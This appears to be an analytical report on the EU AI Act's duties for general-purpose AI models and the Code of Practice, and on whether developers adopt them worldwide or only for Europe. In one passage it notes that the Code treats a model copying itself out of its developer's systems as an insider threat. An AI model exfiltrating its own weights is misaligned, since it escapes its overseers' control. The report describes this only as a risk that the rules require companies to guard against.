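# How EU rules for general-purpose AI models affect developers' practices worldwide

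## What the EU requires of general-purpose model developers

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and companies can build them into many products. Since 2 August 2025, developers of such models have had to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm. Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can enforce these duties, and it does so through its AI Office.

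Most companies that build the largest models are headquartered in the United States or China. A law that binds them in Europe might change how they work everywhere, or only what they submit to EU regulators. They might also have adopted the same practices without it. Telling these possibilities apart requires knowing fairly precisely whom the law binds, what it requires of them and when those requirements take effect.

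### Which models and companies the law covers

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model by its "significant generality" but gives no numerical threshold, which makes it hard for a company to tell whether the law applies to it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) added a threshold about two weeks before the duties began. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset takes roughly that much computation. The threshold is only indicative. The rules don't cover a model that took 10^24 operations to train but can only transcribe speech, though they do cover an unusually versatile model below the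 threshold. The guidelines are not legally binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

Stricter duties apply to systemic-risk models, whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the lower figure, belongs in this class. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies reserve computing capacity before a large training run, so they may have to notify the Commission before the model exists. A developer can argue that its model is less capable than the Act presumes, but not that its safeguards make the model harmless,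 because the Commission regards safeguards as part of meeting the duties.

When developers count operations towards the 10^25 threshold, they must include the computation they spend on private synthetic training data, even data they generate and discard. If they use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a "parent" model, they need not include the computation that went into the parent. A distilled model can therefore come close to the best models in ability while staying under the threshold. The presumption does not apply to such a model, and the Commission may have to designate it.

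A company comes under these rules, wherever it is headquartered, by placing a model on the EU market. This means supplying it there for the first time in the course of business, whether for money or free of charge. The European Commission's guidelines list the usual ways of doing this: an interface for programmers, a cloud service, a download from a public repository, a chatbot on a website, or an app in an app store. A company in San Francisco or Hangzhou that opens its chatbot to users in France has therefore placed the underlying model on the EU market. Before doing so, a developer outside the EU must normally appoint a representative inside it. Amendments to the Act that took effect on 27 July 2026 rewrote several paragraphs of the article on its scope but did not change the one on companies outside the EU (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

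The Commission also treats a developer as the responsible provider when it supplies a model to a customer outside the EU who builds it into a product and sells that product in Europe. The exception is when the developer has excluded use on the EU market "in a clear and unequivocal way", in which case the duties pass to the customer. Companies that adapt someone else's model take on duties of their own only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation, and those duties cover only the modification.

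The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, describes an exception for a model that a company builds into its own system and uses only for internal processes. The processes must not be essential to a product or service for others, and the use must not affect people's rights. The exception does not cover systemic-risk models, so a laboratory that keeps its strongest model for its own staff cannot rely on it. It is less clear whether a model that only staff in California use reaches the EU market.

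### The duties in Articles 53 and 55

Every provider of a general-purpose AI model has four duties under Article 53. The European Commission's *Article 53* page has the wording as it stood after the July 2026 amendments.

The provider must draw up technical documentation covering how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, and give this to the AI Office on request. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the documentation also covers the model's architecture, its data, and the computing resources and energy that went into it. The provider must also give separate information to downstream developers, the companies that intend to build the model into their own products. These companies need to understand what the model can and cannot do, partly because they have their own obligations under the Act.

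The other two duties concern training data. A provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including for finding and respecting rights reservations, which are machine-readable statements by copyright holders that forbid mining their works for data. The best-known way to make one is robots.txt, a text file in which a website's owner lists what automated crawlers should leave alone. How far this duty extends to crawling outside Europe is contested. The provider must also publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content, using a template from the AI Office. This is the only one of the four duties that requires a developer to publish a document.

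Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the two documentation duties and need no EU representative. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, and the exemption does not apply to systemic-risk models. The Commission interprets "free and open-source" strictly. A licence does not qualify if it forbids commercial use or requires a further licence once a product passes a certain number of users. Many models loosely called open would not qualify.

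Article 55 adds four duties for systemic-risk models, and the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page gives the text. A provider must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks "at Union level" that may stem from the model's development, release or use;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
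- protect both the model and the hardware it runs on with an adequate level of cybersecurity.

These duties start well before release. The European Commission considers a model's life to begin when its main training run starts, and counts everything the developer later does to it as work on the same model. Developers have to keep assessing and mitigating risks throughout.

Neither article is specific. Article 55, for example, does not state how many evaluations are enough, who should carry them out, or which attackers "adequate" security should keep out. Lawmakers left those details to a code of practice.

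### The three chapters of the EU Code

Independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the EU Code) in consultation with companies, researchers and civil society, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page describes it as a voluntary tool with separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The transparency and copyright chapters correspond to Article 53, and the safety and security chapter to Article 55. No chapter covers the training-content summary that Article 53 also requires, so every provider has to meet that duty directly, using the template.

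The transparency chapter is short and consists mostly of a form. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a signatory completes a Model Documentation Form before release, keeps it for at least ten years and answers requests from downstream developers within 14 days. The chapter encourages signatories to publish the documentation but does not require it.

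Under the copyright chapter, signatories promise that their crawlers will collect only lawfully accessible material and will not bypass paywalls. The crawlers must obey robots.txt and other widely accepted signals, and must skip websites that European authorities have identified as persistent infringers. Signatories also promise to take technical measures to make infringing outputs less likely and to provide a contact point where copyright holders can complain.

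The safety and security chapter accounts for most of the substance and most of the cost, but it applies only to the few companies with systemic-risk models. A signatory must write a safety framework describing how it will assess and limit severe risks. The company defines tiers of risk, including at least one that its models have not reached, and estimates when they will exceed the highest tier they have reached. It also commits to proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable by its own written criteria. It must send the AI Office the unredacted framework within five business days of completing it. Before each release, it also sends a model report justifying its decision that the model's risks are acceptable.

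METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the chapter with American state laws in a summary last updated in July 2026. According to the summary, signatories must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. They should bring in independent evaluators for new models, unless a model is similarly safe to one that has already passed assessment. The recommended minimum access for evaluators is 20 business days. Signatories' security must at least withstand insiders and non-state outside attackers. The Code counts a model that copies itself out of the company's systems as an insider threat.

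The chapter sets deadlines for reporting incidents. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). It has ten days to report a death and fifteen to report serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

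Other parts of the Code are still open to interpretation. Commitment 8, on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk, requires signatories to divide the work into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. More than a year after the Code appeared, the European Commission published a study of how to interpret this commitment. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) uses legal analysis and practice in other safety-critical industries, and includes a checklist. Companies that signed in August 2025 did not have this guidance, so differences between their early frameworks are weak evidence of bad faith.

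### What signing does in law

Under Article 53(4) of the Act, providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until there is a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request. The next sentence says that "Compliance with European harmonised standards grants providers the presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators must assume a provider complies with the Act until someone shows otherwise. That sentence does not mention codes, although lawyers and journalists often write that signing the EU Code gives a company this presumption. Article 55(2) has the same wording for systemic-risk models, and the European Commission draws the same contrast in its guidelines, where it calls a code of practice a temporary tool.

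The Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, have confirmed that the Code of Practice is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Signatories can therefore use it to show that they comply, but the Commission can still find that they have not shown enough.

Following the Code still has practical advantages. The Commission says it will focus on checking that companies that follow the Code keep their commitments, and it may take those commitments into account when it sets a fine. Companies that stay out have the same duties under Articles 53 and 55 and must show "alternative adequate means" of meeting them. The Commission suggests that they do a gap analysis, which compares their own measures with those in the Code. It also warns that they may face more requests for information, the formal demands for documents or answers that the AI Office can make under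 Article 91.

### Who has signed

When the Commission announced the first signatories on 1 August 2025 there were 26, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews, among them Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The Commission's list in September 2026 was shorter. It had 21 full signatories:

- from the largest American developers and technology companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI;
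- from the rest: AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Mistral AI, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER.

The European Commission gives no reason for the drop and notes that new signatories may take time to appear. Unlike the 21, Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

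Meta is the most prominent developer to have refused to sign. It is not on the list, and METR says it declined and must therefore demonstrate compliance in another way. None of the large Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, is on the list either.

Comparing Meta, which did not sign the Code, with the signatories can at best isolate the effect of the Code. Meta has been subject to the Act since the same day as the signatories, so a practice they share could still come from EU law. The companies also chose whether to sign, and those that already worked as the Code describes had the least to lose by signing.

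### When the duties apply

Three dates govern the rest:

- **2 August 2025:** the duties begin to apply, and new models must meet them.
- **2 August 2026:** the Commission can enforce the duties, including with fines.
- **2 August 2027:** models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 must comply.

The July 2026 amendments postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate category that includes certain safety components of products. Enforcement against model developers still started on schedule, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of recent safety incidents.

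Because the rules take effect in stages, a gap in a company's paperwork in 2026 is not necessarily a breach. The AI Office promised that during the first year it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. The August 2027 deadline may also apply to more models than it seems to. The Commission counts later work by the same developer as part of the original model's life, so on that reading a company could keep improving a model from early 2025 and still have until August 2027 to bring it into line.

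### Three possible outcomes

*Worldwide adoption* means that a developer takes a practice that EU rules require and applies it to its models and users everywhere. For example, a company might set its crawler to obey robots.txt on every website it visits, European or not.

*EU-only compliance* means meeting an EU duty through filings, versions or restrictions that change nothing outside the EU. For example, a developer might write a model report that only the AI Office reads, or switch off a feature just for European users.

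*Change that would have come anyway* means that the developer would have adopted the practice without the EU rules, because of its own plans, pressure from customers or another government's law. METR notes that a California law in effect since 1 January 2026 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. The EU Code requires signatories to give their frameworks to the AI Office, but they need to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. If a company has a full framework on its website in 2026, California's law may therefore be more of a reason than the EU rules.

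Whether a developer follows a practice worldwide or only in the EU is a separate question from whether EU rules caused it. A developer might have adopted a worldwide practice anyway, so it also matters when the practice began and whether its details match something that only EU rules require. The answer can differ between duties within one company, which might run the same crawler worldwide, submit its model reports only to EU regulators, and keep using a safety framework it wrote before the Act existed.

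## The view that EU rules become worldwide practice

People who expect worldwide adoption mostly rely on an argument about trade that is older than the AI Act. The legal scholar Anu Bradford made it in *The Brussels Effect* (2012): the EU can export its standards without treaties or the cooperation of other governments. Foreign companies want European customers, and to reach them they have to follow European rules. They then often follow the same rules everywhere, because running two systems costs more than running one. Bradford calls this the de facto Brussels effect. (In the de jure version, other governments copy EU law.)

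The usual example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law of 2018. According to Bradford, all the leading American technology companies use it as their global privacy policy, and the EU is trying to repeat this with the AI Act. When the Council of the EU approved the Act in 2024, it announced that the law "can set a global standard", which *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* describes as self-congratulatory. Websites have often, but not always, extended GDPR rights to users outside the EU. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) cites a 2019 count in which 58% of popular websites gave American users both the right to have their data erased and the right to take it elsewhere.

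### Bradford's conditions, applied to frontier models

*The European Union in a globalised world* (Bradford, 2021) gives five conditions that must hold before a jurisdiction's rules spread in this way. For frontier models, the most capable ones at any given time, some of these conditions hold better than others.

**Market size.** For EU rules to spread, the EU market must be too valuable for companies to give up. Siegmann and Anderljung estimate that the EU makes up at least 15% of the world AI market, based on three rough methods that gave between 15% and 22%. OpenAI has said that EU countries are among its top markets for subscribers, programmers and business customers. That is enough reason to stay in the EU but a weaker reason to follow its rules elsewhere, because a company with a fifth of its sales in the EU makes the rest outside it, where any rule that makes the product worse costs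 more. However, only a handful of multinational companies build frontier models, and Siegmann and Anderljung think a small group can more easily settle on one approach. They point to the EU's voluntary code of conduct on online hate speech, which Google and Facebook implemented worldwide.

The EU needs regulatory capacity, meaning institutions that can write workable rules and enforce them. It had the experts to write the Code, but its ability to enforce the rules is less certain. The experts who led drafting of the safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and worried that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier. Model developers face fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

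**Strict rules.** EU rules can change what companies do elsewhere only if they are stricter than other governments' rules on at least some points. The Code was stricter than company practice in mid-2025 in at least one respect, because it requires every signatory to consider four listed risks. Henry Papadatos, who had commented on the drafts, wrote in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) that no company's framework then covered all four properly. For instance, Anthropic's did not address manipulation, and Meta's left out loss of control.

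**Targets that cannot easily move.** Companies can move capital out of a jurisdiction that regulates it, but consumers mostly stay. The AI Act applies to models on the EU market, so a developer cannot avoid it by moving its laboratory or data centre. It can still delay or skip a European launch. Siegmann and Anderljung expected some suppliers to release products elsewhere first. If many did, the EU would lose some of the market power the argument depends on.

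**Products that companies cannot cheaply split by region.** Bradford says this condition matters most to the analysis, because it explains why a company follows one rule globally and confines another to Europe. Sometimes the law prevents a split. For example, two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another. In other cases the technology is hard to separate, or separate versions would sacrifice economies of scale. A company may also want a single global brand, and may not want customers elsewhere to learn that it takes less care of them than of Europeans. For a language model, economies of scale matter most, because the developer pays the large cost of training once and each further customer costs comparatively little.

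### A forecast from 2022

Siegmann and Anderljung turned this last condition into a comparison of profits. Suppose a company has decided to stay in the EU and has already paid to make a compliant product. Outside the EU it can sell that product or a separate one. It earns more from the compliant product when

R₁ − V₁ > R₂ − V₂ − F − D

Here R₁ is the compliant product's revenue outside the EU, and V₁ is the running cost of complying there. R₂ and V₂ are the same quantities for the separate product. F is the fixed cost of making the separate product meet other countries' laws, and D is the duplication cost, which covers all spending on developing and maintaining a second version. A company sells one version when the revenue it loses plus any extra running costs are less than the cost of keeping two versions. The formula assumes that a product that complies in the EU complies everywhere.

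D depends mainly on when the two versions split. The study calls an early split "early forking". If a rule affects the training data, the company may have to train twice. If it affects only the user interface, a software setting is enough. Tesla, for example, reduced what its Autopilot could do in Europe with a software update and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

From this, Siegmann and Anderljung judged worldwide adoption reasonably likely for the requirements on documentation, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They thought it plausible for risk management, which companies usually run as one function with mostly fixed costs. Data rules could also spread, unless they pushed companies to train separate models on European data for European users. They expected only a weak effect for labels telling people that they are talking to a machine, because a company can show these only to Europeans.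 The effect could be stronger if customers elsewhere came to see the labels as a sign of quality. For foundation models, roughly what the Act now calls general-purpose models, they thought an effect likely in some cases, depending on whether the final law covered them and whether a separate EU version would have to split off early in development. They expected less effect on Chinese companies, most of which sold little abroad or already kept separate products for foreign markets.

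The study examined the Commission's draft of April 2021, which had no chapter on general-purpose models, and most of its forecasts concern high-risk systems such as medical devices and hiring software. Applying them to Articles 53 and 55 is therefore an extrapolation. Anderljung, who helped make the forecasts, later helped draft the Code's safety chapter, which is part of the rules that were to produce the predicted effect.

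### One model, sold everywhere

In an example with invented figures, a developer spends $500 million training one model and expects $5 billion in worldwide sales, $1 billion of it in the EU. Some of the EU's requirements would be much easier than others for the developer to confine to Europe.

*Training data* is the clearest case of early forking. If the developer decides that EU copyright rules bar part of its data, it can leave that part out of the only model it trains, or train a second model for Europe at a cost of up to another $500 million. Leaving the data out everywhere is cheaper as long as the weaker model reduces the $4 billion in sales outside the EU by less than an eighth. A cheaper way to fork would be to obey rights reservations on European websites, ignore them on others, and train a single model on the result. The main added cost would be telling the two kinds of site apart,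 but whether this approach would satisfy the law depends on how far the copyright duty extends.

The results of *risk testing* apply in every country where a developer offers the same model. Once the developer has paid for the tests, it saves nothing by ignoring the results outside Europe. Siegmann and Anderljung add that an American court might ask why a company that had found a danger through its European procedures did nothing about it at home. A developer could more easily vary the timing of tests by region, releasing a model in the United States first and finishing testing before the European launch. It could also apply some safeguards only in Europe, such as a filter on the model's answers.

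*Weight security* is almost completely indivisible, because a thief needs only one copy of the weights and will take it from the worst-protected site. Guarding only the servers in Europe therefore achieves almost nothing. Weight security may also be the most expensive duty, because the Code's standard covers threats from insiders. Siméon Campos, who founded the risk-management organisation SaferAI, considers insiders much harder to guard against than outsiders, since any employee might be compromised. A developer could avoid the expense only by keeping the model out of the EU.

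A *safety framework* is partly a document and partly a way of running a company. The document is easy to split, because the developer can keep its global policy and write a second text for the EU. Siegmann and Anderljung quote an estimate, from a study for the Commission, that a quality management system for high-risk AI costs €193,000 to €330,000 to set up, plus about €71,000 a year. A frontier developer's framework may well cost several times that and still be very small compared with $500 million. The decisions the framework governs are harder to split. If the Code leads a company to make an executive answerable for each risk, that executive will probably be answerable for people outside Europe too.

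The report to the regulator is designed only for the EU and takes mainly staff time. Any worldwide effect must come from work the company would not otherwise have done, such as estimating how likely a given misuse is.

By contrast, anyone in the world can read a public summary once it is on a website, including competitors in California and copyright lawyers in New York. Reaching these readers takes no extra work, but the company bears the consequences of how they use the information. The developer cannot restrict the readership to Europe, so it has a reason to write as little as the template allows.

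*Product features* are the cheapest to split. A company can check where a user is and switch a feature off, as Tesla did.

Bradford's argument therefore applies most strongly to testing and the security of model weights, and to training data if the copyright duty reaches beyond European websites. It gives much less reason to expect paperwork or product features to be the same everywhere.

### What the Code's drafters and supporters hoped for

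The Code's thirteen authors had input from more than 1,000 companies, researchers and others, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The nine responsible for the safety chapter published a statement alongside it, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They called the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world and said it "can be a starting point for global standards". They made this conditional on regular revisions, for example every two years, and far more staff at the AI Office. They also said they had drafted the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, and warned that the 10^25 threshold might soon cover hundreds of models.

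Papadatos shared this hope on economic grounds, since global companies may find it easier to apply the Code everywhere than to run separate processes for different markets. He also thought signing would bring a presumption of conformity. It does not, so companies gain less by signing than he assumed.

Campos (2025) set out the most detailed expectations in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk given three weeks after the duties began. Campos compared each commitment with what companies did at the time. Developers had been choosing which risks to cover, and now they would all have to cover the same four. They would also have to describe concrete scenarios of harm, finish their tests before release and estimate the level of risk, if only as a range. Campos noted that Google had released Gemini 2.5 well before its system card. Campos's rough guess was that companies would have to meet about 75%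 of the commitments by mid-2026, though security against insiders would probably take longer.

Campos expected the Code to raise "both the floor and the ceiling", and was more hopeful about the ceiling. The Code often calls for the "state of the art", so if researchers develop a better way to assess risk, the AI Office might require it within 8 to 12 months, and other companies or governments could then adopt it. Campos expected the least careful companies to do the minimum, and doubted that the EU alone could change them. This position is more modest than Bradford's, because it depends on new methods spreading and allows that some companies may never adopt them.

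Company representatives had also told him that the Code was a much higher priority for their companies than voluntary promises such as those developers made at the Seoul AI summit in 2024. This is hearsay, but it suggests that the companies were paying attention to the law. They could have responded by changing their practices worldwide or by adding compliance staff in Europe.

The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, a 2026 opinion article, cites Thomson Reuters Foundation data on almost 3,000 companies. Nearly half of those that mention the AI Act in their disclosures are headquartered outside the EU, most often in the United States. These broader figures on corporate attention are harder to use as evidence of developers' practices, because most companies in a sample that size do not train frontier models, and a company can mention a law without changing its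 products in response.

### What developers said when they signed

The developers' own statements from July 2025 give this view limited support. Anthropic welcomed the Code and said that its mandatory frameworks "build upon Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy", the company's safety framework since 2023. OpenAI said in *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* that signing "reinforces" safety measures it had pioneered over several years, and listed its framework, system cards and outside testers. Both companies presented the Code as following practices they already had. OpenAI came closest to a worldwide commitment when it said that it would keep improving its own approach to safety so that its technology benefits everyone, "wherever they are in the world". But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic nor Google promised to apply the Code outside Europe.

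Google was less enthusiastic, and worried in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe. xAI called the copyright provisions an over-reach, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. Meta's global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the company refused to sign because the Code contained measures going "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025).

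Whatever they planned to do, companies had reasons to say they already complied. Saying so makes a developer look responsible and avoids telling American politicians that the EU sets its policies. The companies' objections, in which copyright came up twice, are perhaps more informative because they show where companies expected the rules to be burdensome. A year later, OpenAI gave the EU somewhat more credit. Its *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) says that the company had strengthened its approach to safety and transparency "in line with the EU framework". It also mentions a Frontier Governance Framework, separate from the company's main safety framework, that explains how OpenAI's practices align with the Code and other legal requirements.

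### What the view predicts

If EU rules become worldwide practice, the changes should appear first where it is hardest for developers to keep separate practices for the EU and elsewhere. We would expect developers to finish their risk tests before a model's first release anywhere, including the United States, and to protect every copy of the weights against insiders. We would also expect companies that respect rights reservations to do so on American websites as well as European ones. Anthropic is a good test of the insider protections because, shortly before the Code appeared, it changed its security standard so that, according to Campos, the standard no longer covered insider threats.

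If this view is right, safety frameworks should change toward the Code between mid-2025 and the end of 2026, including in ways that no other government asked for. Anthropic, for example, should have added manipulation to the risks its framework covers. The new material should also appear in the framework that governs all of a company's releases, because a separate European document would be equally consistent with complying only in the EU. Meta's framework should have changed too, since the Act binds Meta as much as it binds the Code's signatories.

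The view implies no strong prediction about model reports, and it is consistent with a few features being unavailable in Europe. It would be hard to defend if developers regularly kept whole models out of the EU, because Bradford's mechanism depends first on companies needing the EU market too much to leave it.

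## The view that compliance stays inside the EU

People who doubt the Brussels effect accept that developers will follow European rules to keep European customers. They don't expect developers to follow those rules in other markets, because most of what the EU requires results in documents, many of which only EU officials read. A company can write documents for one regulator without changing what it does elsewhere.

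### Who reads the documents

The Act and the EU Code together call for six main kinds of document. Only the training-content summary must always be public.

| Document | Who receives it | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The AI Office, in full | A summary, if and insofar as it is needed to assess or mitigate systemic risk |
| Model report | The AI Office, before the model reaches the EU market | A summary, on the same condition and with redactions |
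| Serious-incident reports | The AI Office | Nothing |
| Technical documentation | Regulators, on request | Nothing |
| Information for downstream developers | Companies that build on the model | Nothing |
| Training-content summary | Everyone | The whole document |

An outsider would learn most about whether the Code had changed a company's practice from the model report. According to METR, the report must describe the model's architecture and capabilities and explain how the company identified and analysed the risks. It also covers outside evaluators' work and the safeguards in place. The signatory is the first to judge whether the public needs a summary, and a company that already publishes a long system card can argue that this is enough.

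Incident reports are similarly detailed and private. They must include a root cause analysis. A signatory must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then submit a final report within 60 days.

California's law, by contrast, requires large developers to publish their frameworks and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments and the results. A company can therefore be required to give the AI Office a detailed private report and to publish a summary about the same model under California law.

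### A separate set of documents for the EU

Suppose a company in San Francisco has a safety policy from 2023 and publishes a system card with every launch. It could follow the Code without changing either. It could write a second framework that covers the Code's four risks and send it to the AI Office, compile a model report from its existing test results plus any extra tests the Code requires, and keep the technical documentation on file until a regulator asks for it. Only the training-content summary would have to go on its website.

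Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* argues that large organisations can easily maintain separate compliance teams for different jurisdictions, while mid-sized ones must either limit where they operate or accept legal risk. Privacy law, the field that supporters of the Brussels effect cite most often, also offers a precedent. Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, collected 74 versions of AI developers' privacy policies and found that OpenAI has a separate one for Europe. Changes between versions were concentrated in the passages on the data a company collects itself and in those for international or other specific audiences. The findings show that AI companies write regional documents, but not that they handle data differently in each region, since two policies can describe the same practice.

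California's law may give companies another reason to keep the documents separate. A large developer that breaks a commitment in its published framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Adding the Code's extra commitments to that framework would make the developer liable for them in California too, which it can avoid by putting them in a separate European document. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework shows that a second document is practical, although it also covers legal requirements outside the EU.

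A separate framework for the EU would be hard to confine there, because a signatory has to implement the framework it sends to the AI Office. If the company commits in that framework to testing for manipulation, it must run the test on the same model it sells in the United States. If it then fixed any danger it found only for European users, it would have to explain that decision to Americans.

### Placing a model on the EU market

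The duties in Articles 53 and 55 apply only to developers that place a model on the EU market. This is a narrower test than the one for AI systems, the finished products that companies build on models. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* explains that a company outside Europe can come under the rules for systems just because someone uses the system's output in the EU. A picture generated in India and shared on social media in Europe might be enough. The rules for models have no equivalent, so a developer that supplies a model only in the United States does not take on the model duties if an American customer emails the model's answers to Paris.

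The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer could try to use these limits by selling a model outside the EU first or by keeping it inside the company.

A company that launches elsewhere first can delay its model report, which is due only before the European launch. If it launches in the United States in March and in the EU in September, Americans could use the model for six months before the AI Office receives the report. The other duties are harder to postpone. METR considers a company bound if it has trained, or expects to train, a model above the 10^25 threshold that "is or will be deployed in the EU", and the Commission counts a model's life from the start of its main training run. On that reading, a company that plans a September launch in Europe already has to assess risks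 and protect the weights in March.

A developer with no plans to offer its model in the EU is in a stronger position, at least until its plans change, but only if it also clearly excludes the EU when it supplies the model to other companies.

Keeping a model in-house is legally less certain. Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that models never released publicly may still fall under the Act. A company could reply that its internal model is still a research project and therefore excluded from the Act. That is plausible for a prototype a few researchers are testing, but much less so for a model thousands of employees use daily to write code for products sold in Europe. The research exclusion is also relevant to incidents that happen during research.

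A company that doesn't release its strongest model to customers may avoid the EU's duties for a time, but California still requires large developers to report on models they use internally. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

### Whether developers can divide compliance by market

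J. Christoph argued in an April 2026 essay that the window for a Brussels effect is closing. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises the reasoning. To comply with the GDPR, companies had to rebuild their systems for storing and processing data, and they then had no economic reason to maintain a weaker system for other countries. AI compliance is easier to divide by market, because a company can release the same trained model everywhere and vary the risk assessments and disclosures that come with it. It can give European customers the full documentation and provide only what local law requires elsewhere. Running two tiers is cheap because the company has already paid for the model, which is the expensive part. The duplication cost D in Siegmann and Anderljung's profit comparison is therefore close to zero.

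Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where reducing a risk may eventually mean changing the model itself. EU rules could then affect everyone who uses the model, but only if the EU specifies them early enough. Without guidance, companies build temporary compliance systems based on their own reading of the law, and these later become expensive to unify. The Commission's guidance on dividing responsibility for risk appeared more than a year after the Code, the kind of delay that worries Christoph.

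M. V. Iradukunda had already made the opposing case in October 2025. Schwab and colleagues report the argument that all the Code's safety measures apply to the model, not to the products built on it. On this argument, signatories will treat the Code as their global baseline because customising a model for each market is expensive.

Iradukunda is right about where the measures apply, but they don't necessarily change anything. A duty to test a model changes the model only if the company would otherwise have built it differently. Signatories judge risks by criteria they write themselves, so a company that tests its model and finds the risks acceptable has met a model-level duty but may have produced nothing new except a report. The measures' effect therefore depends largely on whether the AI Office ever tells a developer that its criteria or safeguards are inadequate.

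The best counterexample so far comes from a different part of the Act, Article 50, which requires providers of AI systems to mark AI-generated content so that software can recognise it. Anthropic does this for text by slightly influencing which words its models choose, and it applies the technique worldwide. Slaughter and May report that the company explicitly linked this decision to the Act, but suggest that the real reason may have been to save computing power, because serving a different model in each region takes a great deal of it. That reason would still support Bradford's theory, which relies on companies wanting to avoid the cost of a second version. The example shows that the mechanism can work for large language models, but it is weak evidence about Articles 53 and 55, where most of the requirements don't change a model's output.

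### Doubts about the EU's power

Other sceptics think the EU lacks the power to change how American companies work. Anton Leicht says that the EU has repeatedly delayed the Act's implementation and that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile. Rules with effects abroad used to succeed partly because few politicians paid attention to them, but the US government now treats control over AI development as a strategic priority.

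Tech Policy Press' *The EU AI Policy Pivot* adds that the EU can weaken a law by stretching its exceptions in the name of flexibility, without amending it. European policymakers have reason to do this quietly, because openly giving in to American pressure would expose the EU's regulatory autonomy "as a mirage".

The July 2026 delay to the rules for high-risk systems supports these arguments, while the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in November, which Uuk reported, count against them. Prović (2025) said in *From Code to Compliance* that the Code's success would depend on political will and the institutional capacity to enforce it, which is still a fair description. But weak enforcement doesn't really support the view that compliance stays inside the EU, because companies that expect no penalties have less reason to comply there too.

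In *The EU AI Act in a Global Perspective* (2025), Marco Almada, a legal scholar at the University of Luxembourg, also expects the Act to have limited reach as a global standard. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* credits Almada and Anca Radu with one reason, which is that the EU legislated ahead of international efforts at the G7, the OECD and the Council of Europe. CEPA uses this to explain why few governments have copied the Act, but it tells us less about companies. Bradford's mechanism requires the EU to be stricter than other governments, and the EU remains stricter if they don't copy its rules. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions, not including the United States or China, and found that none outside the EU imposes a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models.

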